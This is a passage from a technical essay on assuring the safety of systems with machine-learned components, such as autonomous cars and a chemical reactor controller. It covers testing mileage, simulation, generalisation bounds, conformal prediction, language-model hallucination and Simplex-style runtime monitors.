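In this formula, the required mileage also depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who starts at even odds needs 273 million miles, almost exactly what RAND calculated, and one who starts 95 percent sure needs none. The safety argument therefore depends mainly on what justifies the 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems that contain no learned parts and that engineers can verify, the record of similar systems, and simulation. These are sensible sources, but 90 percent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a lot to expect from them. With a simple protection system, an assessor can sometimes also appeal to the possibility that the software has no faults, but *Demonstrating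 Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) excludes that possibility for vehicles that rely on machine learning.

The method also never supports a claim better than the original design goal, however long the system runs without failure. When failures do occur, it can require far more testing than RAND's method. After 43 deaths, showing a death rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers would take 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by RAND's calculation.

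For an updated car, the assessor also states how confident he is that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a failure.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles required |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | none |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |

The figure in the last row is surprisingly high, since a car assessed from scratch needed only 69 million. The from-scratch assessor was 90 percent sure that the car met the design goal. The assessor of the update has no such belief about the new version and is only 80 percent sure that it is no worse than its predecessor. A small doubt about an update can therefore require more testing than all the testing done before it.

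Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found a similar ratio for an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. Given 90 percent confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced about 120 summer ones.

All these calculations treat each mile or scenario as an independent draw with a fixed chance of failure, which is at best an approximation. They also depend on detailed records. A monitor that decides when a car should brake can err by braking unnecessarily or by failing to brake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when a log counts errors without separating the two kinds, even an assessor trying to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims.

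### Choosing the dangerous situations

Most hours of motorway driving are uneventful, so testers learn little from them. Scenario testing skips those hours and puts the system in situations where it might fail.

Testing only the dangerous situations can greatly reduce the hours required. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 1,000 hours of driving. To keep deaths from this cause below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the car's failure rate must be below one in 100,000 such encounters. By the 3/λ rule, showing this takes 300,000 trials without a failure. At 30 seconds each, that is 2,500 hours, compared with 300 million hours of ordinary driving. If the 10⁻⁸ limit must cover 100 equally common situations, each needs 30 million trials. The total is then 25 million hours, which is too many for a test track but feasible in simulation on a large bank of computers.

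The calculation requires testers to know how often each situation occurs and to list every situation that matters, and both are hard to do. A dangerous situation missing from the list adds an unknown amount to the failure rate, and more trials of the other situations do not reduce that amount.

One way to plan test coverage is to list road layouts and, for each layout, the movements that traffic can make. At an ordinary crossroads, the car under test can turn left, turn right or go straight on. Each of the other three approaches can be empty or hold one vehicle making any of those three movements. That gives 3 × 4³, or 192 patterns. Five kinds of weather and three levels of light bring the total to 2,880, which still leaves out differences in speed, cyclists and second cars in a lane. A team can cover all these patterns and still miss the combination of speed and timing that causes a crash.

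Testers also cannot shorten the list by keeping only the hardest cases because, according to Sifakis, a car that passes those may still fail easier ones. In Wu's interview with him, *Turing Award Winner Sifakis* (2026), he adds that a car that performs each manoeuvre safely may still fail when it has to combine several.

Coverage inside the network has proved no easier to establish. Some researchers have adapted coverage measures from ordinary software testing, for instance by counting the neurons that a set of tests activates. Bensalem and colleagues explain why this may reveal little about safety. A line of code has a definite purpose, so a line that no test has run is a specific gap, but a single neuron usually has no identifiable purpose. A test set can therefore activate every neuron without testing the property in question. No coverage criterion for learned components is generally accepted,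 so nobody can say when a set of scenarios is complete enough to stop testing.

### The argument over simulated miles

Simulation is the only practical way to run millions of trials. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on real roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The link between simulated and real miles is missing, and Sifakis also objects that companies quote simulated totals without saying which scenarios, weather and vehicle configurations they cover. Those details matter because ten billion miles of dry, empty motorway would be nearly worthless as evidence.

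Those who rely on simulation can reasonably answer that they don't need to treat a simulated mile as a real one. A failure found in simulation is useful however many miles were simulated. They can also rerun a real incident with a detail changed. Researchers have done this with public-road data to estimate what would have happened without an intervention. Zhao and colleagues would let failure-free simulated driving raise the assessor's prior confidence before road tests begin. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, Kalra and Paddock listed simulators among the methods that should supplement road testing. Bensalem and colleagues want simulation of the whole system at sufficient fidelity.

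All of these uses except finding bugs depend on how well the simulator matches the road, and testers can measure that by staging the same scenario in both. The chance of failing on the road is at most the chance of failing in simulation plus the chance of passing in simulation and then failing on the road. Simulation can make the first term as small as needed, but only real trials can shrink the second, and the 3/λ rule applies to them too. If 3,000 staged runs produce no case where the simulator passed a car that then failed, the chance of such a mismatch is below one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. For the pedestrian behind the van, who appears once in 1,000 hours, that limits the failure rate only to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is a hundred times too high.

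Testers can do better by comparing measurements instead of passes and failures. Suppose that in 200 staged emergency stops the simulated gap to the pedestrian never differs from the real one by more than 40 centimetres, and that in millions of simulated stops the car always leaves at least two metres. A collision would then require a simulator error five times larger than any the testers saw. Because the behaviour of brakes and tyres changes smoothly with speed and load, this is strong evidence that they would stop the real car in time. The same reasoning applies to the reactor, whose simulation chemists can check against small-scale runaway experiments in a laboratory.

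Simulation provides much weaker evidence for the camera network that has to detect the pedestrian. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software, unlike a beam under load, can go from correct to wrong without a gradual decline. A network that recognises a thousand simulated pedestrians may miss a real one because of a reflection that the simulator does not render, and no measured margin would reveal this in advance.

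## Learning theory: what it guarantees about errors on new data

Testing measures how often a finished system fails. Learning theorists try to work out beforehand how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. They call the difference between its two error rates the generalisation gap, and a mathematical limit on that gap a generalisation bound. A tight enough bound would be the advance limit on errors that the critics want for the reactor controller.

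### The classical guarantee

If 1,000 people each flip a fair coin ten times, at least one of them will probably get ten heads. Similarly, training searches a huge number of possible models and keeps one that does well on the training examples, possibly by chance. The classical guarantee gives a number of examples that is enough to make this unlikely.

Suppose training picks a model from a finite set H, using n examples drawn independently from the same source as the future data. For any one model fixed in advance, the chance that its training error understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the |H| models is at most |H| times as large. Setting |H|e^(−2nε²) equal to a small number δ and solving for n gives

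n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no model in H has a true error more than ε above its training error. The guarantee therefore covers any model in H that training produces.

Consider a small network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits. There are 2^(32,000,000) such networks, so ln|H| is about 22 million. For a gap below one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula requires

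n ≥ (22,000,000 + 3) / 0.0002 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ examples.

The number of parameters accounts for almost all of the examples required, since the confidence term adds only 3 to a sum of 22 million. But networks of this size learn well from tens of thousands of examples, about a million times fewer than the formula requires.

### The random-label experiment

One possible explanation is that large networks in effect behave like a much smaller set of simple models. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a 2026 discussion of the puzzle, explains that such a network could not fit meaningless data, so its training error on that data would be high.

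Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. With the true labels, the network classified every training image correctly and 86 percent of new ones. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again matched every training label, but it scored 9.8 percent on new images, about what guessing achieves. On ImageNet, a similar network learned 95 percent of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

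The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same network and training procedure, but the gap was 14 points in one and 90 in the other. Any bound that depends only on the network and the procedure must therefore be at least 90 points, even for the run where the gap was 14. This ruled out several standard explanations, including those based on the richness of the model set or on how little one training example affects the result. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation, and found that they help somewhat but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good results on new data.

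For this experiment, with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 images, the classical formula limits the gap to about 1,900 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100 percent, so this limit rules nothing out, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

This failure matters less to a safety assessor than to a theorist. If the assessor keeps some examples back from training and tests the finished network on them, there is only one model to consider, so ln|H| is zero. The formula then requires 3 / 0.0002, or 15,000, examples to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. Anyone who can collect that many labelled cases can measure average error directly. Without a theory, however, they cannot explain why the network succeeded or predict when it will stop succeeding.

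### Counting bits instead of parameters

Newer bounds look at the particular network that training produced. Before training, the analyst fixes a code that gives every possible model a description in bits, and allots a larger share of δ to models with shorter descriptions. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give the result for a model whose description takes L bits:

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

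If L is 32 bits for each parameter, this is the classical guarantee again. If the trained network can be compressed into a much smaller file, L is the size of that file. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are the general form. The analyst gives each model a probability before seeing the data, and the bound loosens as training moves further from those initial probabilities.

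Compression also explains the random-label results. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reports that networks trained on true labels compress well, while a network that has memorised random labels needs a file larger than the training data, and the bound on its error is 100 percent. The paper's bounds on real data, at 95 percent confidence, were as follows.

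| Image collection | Error from guessing | Bound from compression alone | Bound after training on part of the data first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The figures in the last column look much better, but the paper itself explains that they amount to little more than a test on held-out data. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows that a bound from held-out data depends only on the number of held-out cases and the error on them, so a model add-on of a thousand bits and one of a million bits get the same guarantee if they make the same number of mistakes. Only the compression column explains anything about learning, and its upper bound on the error rate for ImageNet is 93.5 percent.

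Results for language models are stronger, although the unit is less intuitive. These models predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Random guessing has a loss of about 11, the training loss is about 2, and the bound limits the gap between training loss and loss on new text to about 1.8. In probabilities, the model on average assigns the right token about 14 percent on its training text, and the bound guarantees at least 2 percent on new text, compared with 0.002 percent for guessing.

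Qiu and colleagues tightened this bound by describing the training process instead of the parameters. A "student" model generates candidate training texts from its own predictions, and a stronger "teacher" model selects which of them the student learns from. The list of selections is enough to rebuild the student, so it serves as the student's compressed file. The list needs bits only where teacher and student disagree, so it takes about one bit per parameter for models trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. By the paper's formula, this lowers the limit on the gap from about 2.1, for a file with four bits per parameter, to roughly 0.7. The bound also tightens as models grow, which matches what developers observe.

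The guarantee covers the student, but not a model trained in the ordinary way, and it limits only the loss on the next token of ordinary text. Finzi and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out what this implies for the quality of whole passages a model writes, so the guarantee is still far from covering the advice a model would give a plant operator.

### A theory of average behaviour

Some theorists have turned away from guarantees. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging, and that it resembles physics more than classical learning theory. It would describe how networks change during training and accurately predict overall quantities, as the gas laws predict pressure without following each molecule. Their evidence includes simplified networks with exact mathematical solutions,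 rules for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones, and signs that different networks develop similar internal representations.

Researchers have found empirically that the part of a language model's loss that depends on the number of training tokens, D, shrinks roughly as 1/D^0.37. Developers use such laws to decide how large a model to build and how much data to gather. If this law held exactly, cutting that part of the loss by a factor of ten would take about 500 times as much data. If a camera network's error rate fell at the same rate, reducing it from 3 percent to 10⁻⁸ would take more than 10¹⁷ times as much data. Image networks follow different exponents, but no plausible exponent makes data alone a practical way to reach the failure rates in the SIL table.

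Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, such as whether training favours simple functions in some precise sense. They expect a theory that extends to large language models to take considerably longer, noting that major sciences have usually needed several decades. They expect human scientists using AI to develop it, and doubt that AI alone will suddenly do so. Much of the work they describe is experimental, so faster theorem-proving would shorten only part of it.

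They deliberately prioritize accurate average predictions over worst-case bounds, so their forecast is not an estimate of when safety guarantees will arrive. Such a theory could make industrial AI cheaper to build and easier to understand without making rare failures easier to predict.

### Why a tight bound would still not be enough

Suppose theorists found a perfect bound showing that the reactor controller chooses a wrong valve setting in only one second out of a million. Two years contain 63 million seconds, so the controller could be wrong for 63 of them. All 63 could come just as the reaction starts to run away, and the tank would overheat even though the bound still held.

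Training makes this worse because, as the National Academies committee explains, learning algorithms reach a low overall error rate by making more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. The bound also assumes that examples are independent, which is false in a plant, where readings one second apart are nearly identical. The 63 million readings may hold only as much information as a few thousand separate situations.

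Every bound so far also assumes that future data come from the same source as the training data. The committee distinguishes three ways this can go wrong:

- The training data miss part of the operational design domain, for example stop signs in heavy snow.
- The data came from a simulator that differs from reality.
- The mix changes, so that cases that used to be rare become common, as when a hospital with different patients adopts a diagnostic system.

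A racing drone that learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, according to the National Academies report. When the organisers altered the track slightly, human champions easily beat the drone.

Theorists do have a bound for changed conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved that for any model h in a set H,

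e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here e_S(h) is the model's error on the old data S, and e_T(h) is its error on the new data T. The term ½ d(S, T) is the largest change, between old and new data, in how often any two models in H disagree. Engineers can estimate it from the inputs alone, without labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on old and new data that a single model in H could achieve.

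If the controller errs on 1 percent of readings with the old catalyst, the disagreement term is 5 points and λ is 1 point, the bound allows an error rate of up to 7 percent with the new catalyst. But engineers cannot check the value of λ from the inputs alone. The new catalyst might need more coolant at the same readings where the old one needed less. No single controller would then be right for both, so λ would be large, and engineers would find this out only by collecting correct answers under the new conditions.

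With large networks, the disagreement term can also make the bound vacuous. A set of models that can fit random labels usually contains two that agree on nearly every clear photograph and disagree on nearly every foggy one, which pushes the term towards 100 percent. Actual networks often do much better than this worst case, so a network with a vacuous bound may still work in fog. The assessor needs evidence from fog to find out.

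### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the question of why a network works. It turns the output of any model into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The user needs some labelled cases that played no part in training, called calibration cases. With 999 of them and an accepted error rate of 10 percent, the procedure for a camera network has four steps:

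1. Run the network on each calibration case and compute a score, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. A high score means that the correct answer surprised the network.
2. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 900 as the threshold.
4. For a new image, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were correct, and keep every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

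This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking of scores. It falls within the first 900 places 90 percent of the time, and the set then contains the true label. This holds even if the network is poor, though its sets will be larger. A planner can still use a set such as "pedestrian or cyclist" by leaving enough room for either.

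The 90 percent is an average over both calibration sets and new images. For a particular calibration set of 999 cases, the true figure usually lies between 88 and 92 percent.

At the failure rates that safety engineers want, the method is limited in the same way as testing, by the number of cases it needs. For an error rate of 10⁻⁸, the threshold sits at position (n + 1) × (1 − 10⁻⁸), and that position exists among n scores only if n is at least 10⁸ − 1. With fewer than about 100 million calibration cases, only the set containing every possible label carries the guarantee, and that set is useless. Even with 100 million, there is a 37 percent chance that the calibration set leaves the true error rate above 10⁻⁸. Being 95 percent sure that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million cases, the same number as the failure-free hours in the earlier calculation for Sifakis's target.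 As with benchmark accuracy, the rate is per prediction, not per hour.

The guarantee also holds only on average, not in each situation. Suppose nine in ten images are taken in daytime, and the sets contain the right label for 95 percent of those but only 45 percent of the night images. Overall, the sets contain the right label for 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 percent of images, as guaranteed, but the car is unsafe at night. Engineers can and should calibrate separately for night driving, but each separate guarantee needs its own calibration cases, and the most dangerous situations have the fewest.

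Calibration can also go out of date. The National Academies committee notes that calibrating a system takes comparatively little data, as long as the data closely resemble what the system meets in use. For some predictions, the system can keep recalibrating as it runs. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can check its prediction a few seconds later, but a controller that predicts whether a reaction will run away almost never gets that feedback.

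### Why language models make confident errors

Plants increasingly consult language models about maintenance and procedures, and a common problem is that the models state wrong answers confidently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces this to two statistical causes.

One source of false statements is the initial training on large amounts of text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid, so a model that would often misjudge statements must also often produce false ones. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. For these, the paper proves that if a model's probabilities match its training data, its error rate will be at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in that data. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear only once, the model will get at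 least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The tightening torque of a valve in one plant is this kind of fact, and it may appear in a single manual or nowhere.

The other cause is the way developers grade models afterwards. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never lowers the score, and a model tuned to score well learns to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

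The result does not make such errors inevitable, since a model can decline to answer, and a company can require it to look up the torque in the plant's own documents. Changing the scoring is also much easier than building a theory of deep learning. It would make a model more likely to express uncertainty, but the model would still have to estimate its chance of being right, and that estimate can fail under distribution shift like any other prediction.

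### What the National Academies committee says is missing

Most of the research agenda in the National Academies report on learning and uncertainty concerns these same weaknesses.

| Gap | What the committee asks for | An example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Tools for specifying and collecting training data, and public benchmarks that rate the harm in each scenario | Few public data sets exist for safety-critical tasks |
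| Changing conditions | Learning algorithms, with theory, that work across many mixes of scenarios | Standard theory assumes one fixed distribution |
| False clues | Practical ways to prevent or detect reliance on links that are not causal | A classifier told bears from dogs by the snow behind them |
| Explanation | Methods, usable at scale, for tracing a prediction to its inputs or training examples | Current methods take a lot of manual work |
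| Expressing uncertainty | A general method for complicated predictions | The future paths of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian nearby |
| Calibrating uncertainty | A general way to make stated probabilities match what happens | Engineers now do this case by case |

Above all, the committee wants to replace a single average error rate with a target for each scenario, stricter where errors would do more harm. This would directly address the reactor's 63 bad seconds. The committee also warns that a single model built to withstand every change may be too conservative to perform well, and suggests combining several models or adapting in real time. No method yet exists for answering some of its questions, such as how to bound in advance the shift a system will meet, or how to estimate how many kinds of object are missing from the training data.

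### Whether system design can make up for weak guarantees

Many engineers would answer that no component needs a guarantee of 10⁻⁸. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on systems with learned parts, advises designers to treat a model as an unreliable component that will be wrong at unknown times for unknown reasons, and to design the rest of the system so that its mistakes do no harm. The National Academies committee agrees that perception will never be perfect. It treats a component's accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of more data and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and check again when it is closer.

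As with the reactor and its trip system, components with modest error rates appear to combine into a very low rate of dangerous errors. The car meets the pedestrian behind the van once in 1,000 hours. Suppose the camera misidentifies one such pedestrian in 10,000, and in 99 percent of those cases it signals that it is unsure, so the car slows in time. The rate of dangerous errors is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

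The 99 percent is harder to show. Showing it with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 misidentifications, all of them flagged, and at one misidentification in 10,000 encounters, collecting 300 takes about 3 million encounters. Showing directly that unflagged errors happen less than once in a million encounters takes the same number. The design therefore saves testing only if engineers can produce the camera's mistakes on purpose, or if the backup is simple enough to verify separately, as the reactor's trip is.

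Mistakes produced on purpose may not resemble those that occur on the road. The committee points out that networks learn only the features their training task requires, so a network can represent an object that is new in some other respect in the same way as a familiar one. It adds that the assumption that the training data varied in all the respects that matter "cannot be checked prior to deployment". *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, says that engineers find it hard to combine probabilistic guarantees across a large system that also contains ordinary software.

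## Engineering methods for systems with learned components

Engineers have a procedure for building dependable systems out of imperfect parts. It works for pumps, relays and conventional software, and standards such as IEC 61508 prescribe it. Most proposals for industrial AI try to fix this procedure where it fails for learned components, while Sifakis and his co-authors want to redesign more of it.

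### The traditional process and where it breaks

Engineers often draw the process as a V. They work down the left side from the whole system to its smallest parts, then up the right side, testing each level against the matching description. For the reactor, the steps would be:

1. The team carries out a hazard analysis, which lists everything that could hurt someone, such as a runaway or a toxic leak, and estimates how severe and how frequent each event would be.
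2. It writes a requirement for each hazard whose risk is too high. The tank might have to stay below 180°C with a failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁸ per hour.
3. It decomposes the system, giving the controller, the trip and the cooling pump each a share of that allowance.
4. It specifies each component. For example, whenever the temperature is above 170°C, the controller must open the coolant valve at least 80 percent within one second.
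5. It builds the components, tests each one against its specification, then connects them and tests them together.
6. It checks the finished plant against the original list of hazards.

Every test lists the number of the requirement it checks, and every requirement refers to a hazard. If the chemists lower the limit to 175°C, the team can look up which specifications, code and tests the change affects. The process is also meant to expose mistakes early because, as the National Academies committee explains, errors cost far more to fix late in a project than in the requirements phase.

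With a learned controller, the team can still complete the first four steps, since the reactor's specification is numerical, but the fifth is harder. A programmer would write the 170°C rule as a few lines of code that a reviewer can find, whereas training spreads whatever the network learns of the rule over thousands of weights that nobody can identify. When a test fails, there is no faulty line to correct, so the team adds examples and retrains. Retraining may cause a test that passed last week to fail, so the team has to repeat all the tests. It also finds each flaw only after training, when repairs are expensive.

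For a camera network the chain breaks earlier, because training images must serve as the specification. The committee notes that many machine learning teams reuse images collected for another purpose. It concludes that the established safeguards against systematic software faults generally don't suit technologies that are "not specification driven".

### Specifying the data and the operating conditions

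One fix is to write requirements for the training data. For the reactor, the team might require 200 hours of records in each five-degree band of coolant temperature, some with a clean cooling jacket and some with one coated in scale, plus simulated runaways that chemists have checked in the laboratory. The team can then trace a hazard to a data requirement and that requirement to a test. An assessor can confirm that the records exist, but not that the network learned what it should from them.

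This works when a few numbers can describe the conditions. Images are much harder, because photographs are all far from one another when compared pixel by pixel, and engineers have no obvious way to measure which conditions a collection of them covers. The committee also blames machine learning researchers, who prefer models that work everywhere and so define the intended conditions only as whatever the data span.

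The operational design domain limits where the system may run. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI in power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks. It cites ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. The standard emphasises defining the domain, detecting when the system has left it, and then falling back to safe behaviour.

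It is difficult to detect when a plant's operating conditions fall outside a model's training data. A simple rule can spot a heatwave from the reactor's coolant temperature, but no ordinary sensor detects a new catalyst, so the plant relies on the purchasing department to report the change. Learned models are also unreliable at identifying whether their training data cover a new input.

### A monitor and a trusted fallback

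The best-known approach is to assume that the learned component may do anything and to limit the damage it can cause. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, called this principle "using simplicity to control complexity", and the Simplex architecture applies it.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or alter any item. A checker then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order, which is much less work than sorting. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final result is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even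 if a person did the sorting in its place.

A controller's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. The monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command. If it could, the monitor allows the command, and otherwise it hands control to the simple controller. Sha's industrial example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses the control laws of the 747, which by then had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

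The monitor has to act well before the system reaches a dangerous state. Suppose the reactor's fallback stops the feed and opens the coolant valve fully, and engineers can prove that it recovers the tank from any temperature up to 178°C. If the temperature can rise two degrees while the valves move and the thermometer can be wrong by one, the monitor must switch to the fallback at 175°C. If engineers can prove recovery only up to 170°C, the monitor must switch at 167°C. With this weaker proof the reactor is still safe, but the learned controller loses eight degrees in which it might have made more product.

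Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this drawback for mobile robots that follow a path. Their system works out the region from which a fallback controller can recover under current conditions, instead of relying on one fixed region. It also chooses among several fallback controllers. The system stayed safe when the team injected faults, and it protected the robot from a controller trained to imitate examples.

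Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the architecture around neural components on two physical machines. One was a pendulum that a rotating arm must keep upright, with equations simple enough for the team to calculate the states from which the fallback can recover. The other was a small rover. Nobody could write equations covering every unsafe situation for the rover, so the team set limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. In both cases the fallback prevented faults in the learned component from making the machine fail. These are laboratory demonstrations, and the rover's limits rest on engineering judgement rather than calculation.

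Both parts ran on one chip, in separate compartments that keep a crash or cyberattack in the neural part from reaching the safety part. This meets one of Sha's conditions, that the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one. He also requires the simple part to run on time and to keep working under every fault the designers have considered. Nesti and colleagues add that switching back and forth between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable.

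Simplex can also avoid the testing problem that every new version restarts the count of failure-free hours. If the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback, engineers can retrain the network as often as they like. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that this holds only under conditions that nobody had stated precisely, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. The paper is a draft, but the concern is reasonable, because a monitor cannot protect a plant against a state that its sensors don't detect.

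A monitor that checks each command for immediate danger can keep a vehicle safe but leave it unable to finish its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to address this by checking whether the vehicle can still reach its remaining checkpoints.

### One fault that defeats both parts

The arithmetic of a monitored system looks very good until the two parts share a weakness. Suppose the learned reactor controller issues an unsafe command 10⁻³ times an hour, or about once in six weeks, and the monitor misses 1 in 10,000. Leave the separate trip aside and assume that every missed command overheats the tank. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the tank overheats at a rate of

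10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Now suppose that 1 percent of the unsafe commands come from a stuck thermometer that both parts read. The controller receives a reading of 150°C from a tank at 172°C and closes the valve. The monitor receives the same reading and allows it. The rate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour.

| Share of unsafe commands that also blind the monitor | Overheating per hour | About once in |
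|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |
| 0.01 percent | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 570 years |
| 0.1 percent | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 years |
| 1 percent | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |

In the last row, the shared fault causes 99 percent of the danger, so even a monitor that never missed anything else would remove only 1 percent. Reaching Sifakis's 10⁻⁸ would require the shared fault to cause fewer than 1 in 100,000 unsafe commands. To show that by counting, the plant would have to collect about 300,000 unsafe commands, none of them caused by a shared fault, which would take 300 million hours at this controller's rate. Engineers instead have to argue from the design that shared faults are rare enough. They can give the monitor its own thermometer, of a different type and with separate wiring, and have it watch the pressure too.

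The nuclear industry worries most about software faults shared by all identical copies, according to *GURU* (2026), which describes a rule-checked system of AI agents for engineering work. The industry's established defence is to use different designs. The main evidence on how independently different designs fail is still the experiment with 27 program versions in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986).

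Students at two American universities wrote the versions, each of which decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked separately from one specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests. On a million random inputs, six versions never failed and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs.

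Their counts also show how much a second design reduces failures. A single version failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, and a typical pair failed together on about 13. Adding a different design therefore cut failures roughly 50-fold. An assessor who assumed independence and multiplied the two rates would have expected about 0.4 joint failures in a million, a reduction of nearly 2,000-fold.

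The programmers made ordinary mistakes. Several compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Different people tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small program, and that using different versions might still help. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the pair accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their paper also describes using two versions to detect errors, which needs much less independence. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the wing flaps, and the system disconnects if they disagree. Swedish railway signals turned red in the same situation. Both designs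 depend on having a safe action to take when the programs disagree.

Two neural networks trained on similar data are likely to share failures too, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors, such as a simple obstacle detector beside a neural one. AI that writes code has made extra versions of a program easier to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed experiments with many versions. But these versions may share errors, because if one language model writes both the reactor's controller and its monitor, the same misreading of the requirement can end up in both. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) raises this problem for AI-written software generally, since the checker may fail in the same ways as the program's author.

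### Contracts and safety cases

Contracts between components are meant to restore the decomposition step. Zheng and colleagues propose that a camera network deliver more than the label "pedestrian". Its contract would also specify the units and coordinates, how long each observation stays valid, the evidence behind it, its uncertainty, and the conditions under which the estimate is reliable. Many of these requirements would be probabilistic. A contract for a learned estimate of the reactor's internal temperature might require an error below two degrees for 99 percent of readings, provided that the coolant is between 5 and 25°C and the approved catalyst is used. Zheng and colleagues stress that writing a contract guarantees nothing by itself, because somebody still has to show that the component meets it.

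Engineers can rebuild some of the chain even for a system that already exists. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe such a project for a robot arm that grasps space debris. The team wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English with exact meanings, proved some properties of the software and used monitors to check others while it ran. The monitors caught the faults the team injected. Tests on the physical rig also revealed hardware limitations in cases where the simulation had seemed to satisfy the requirements.

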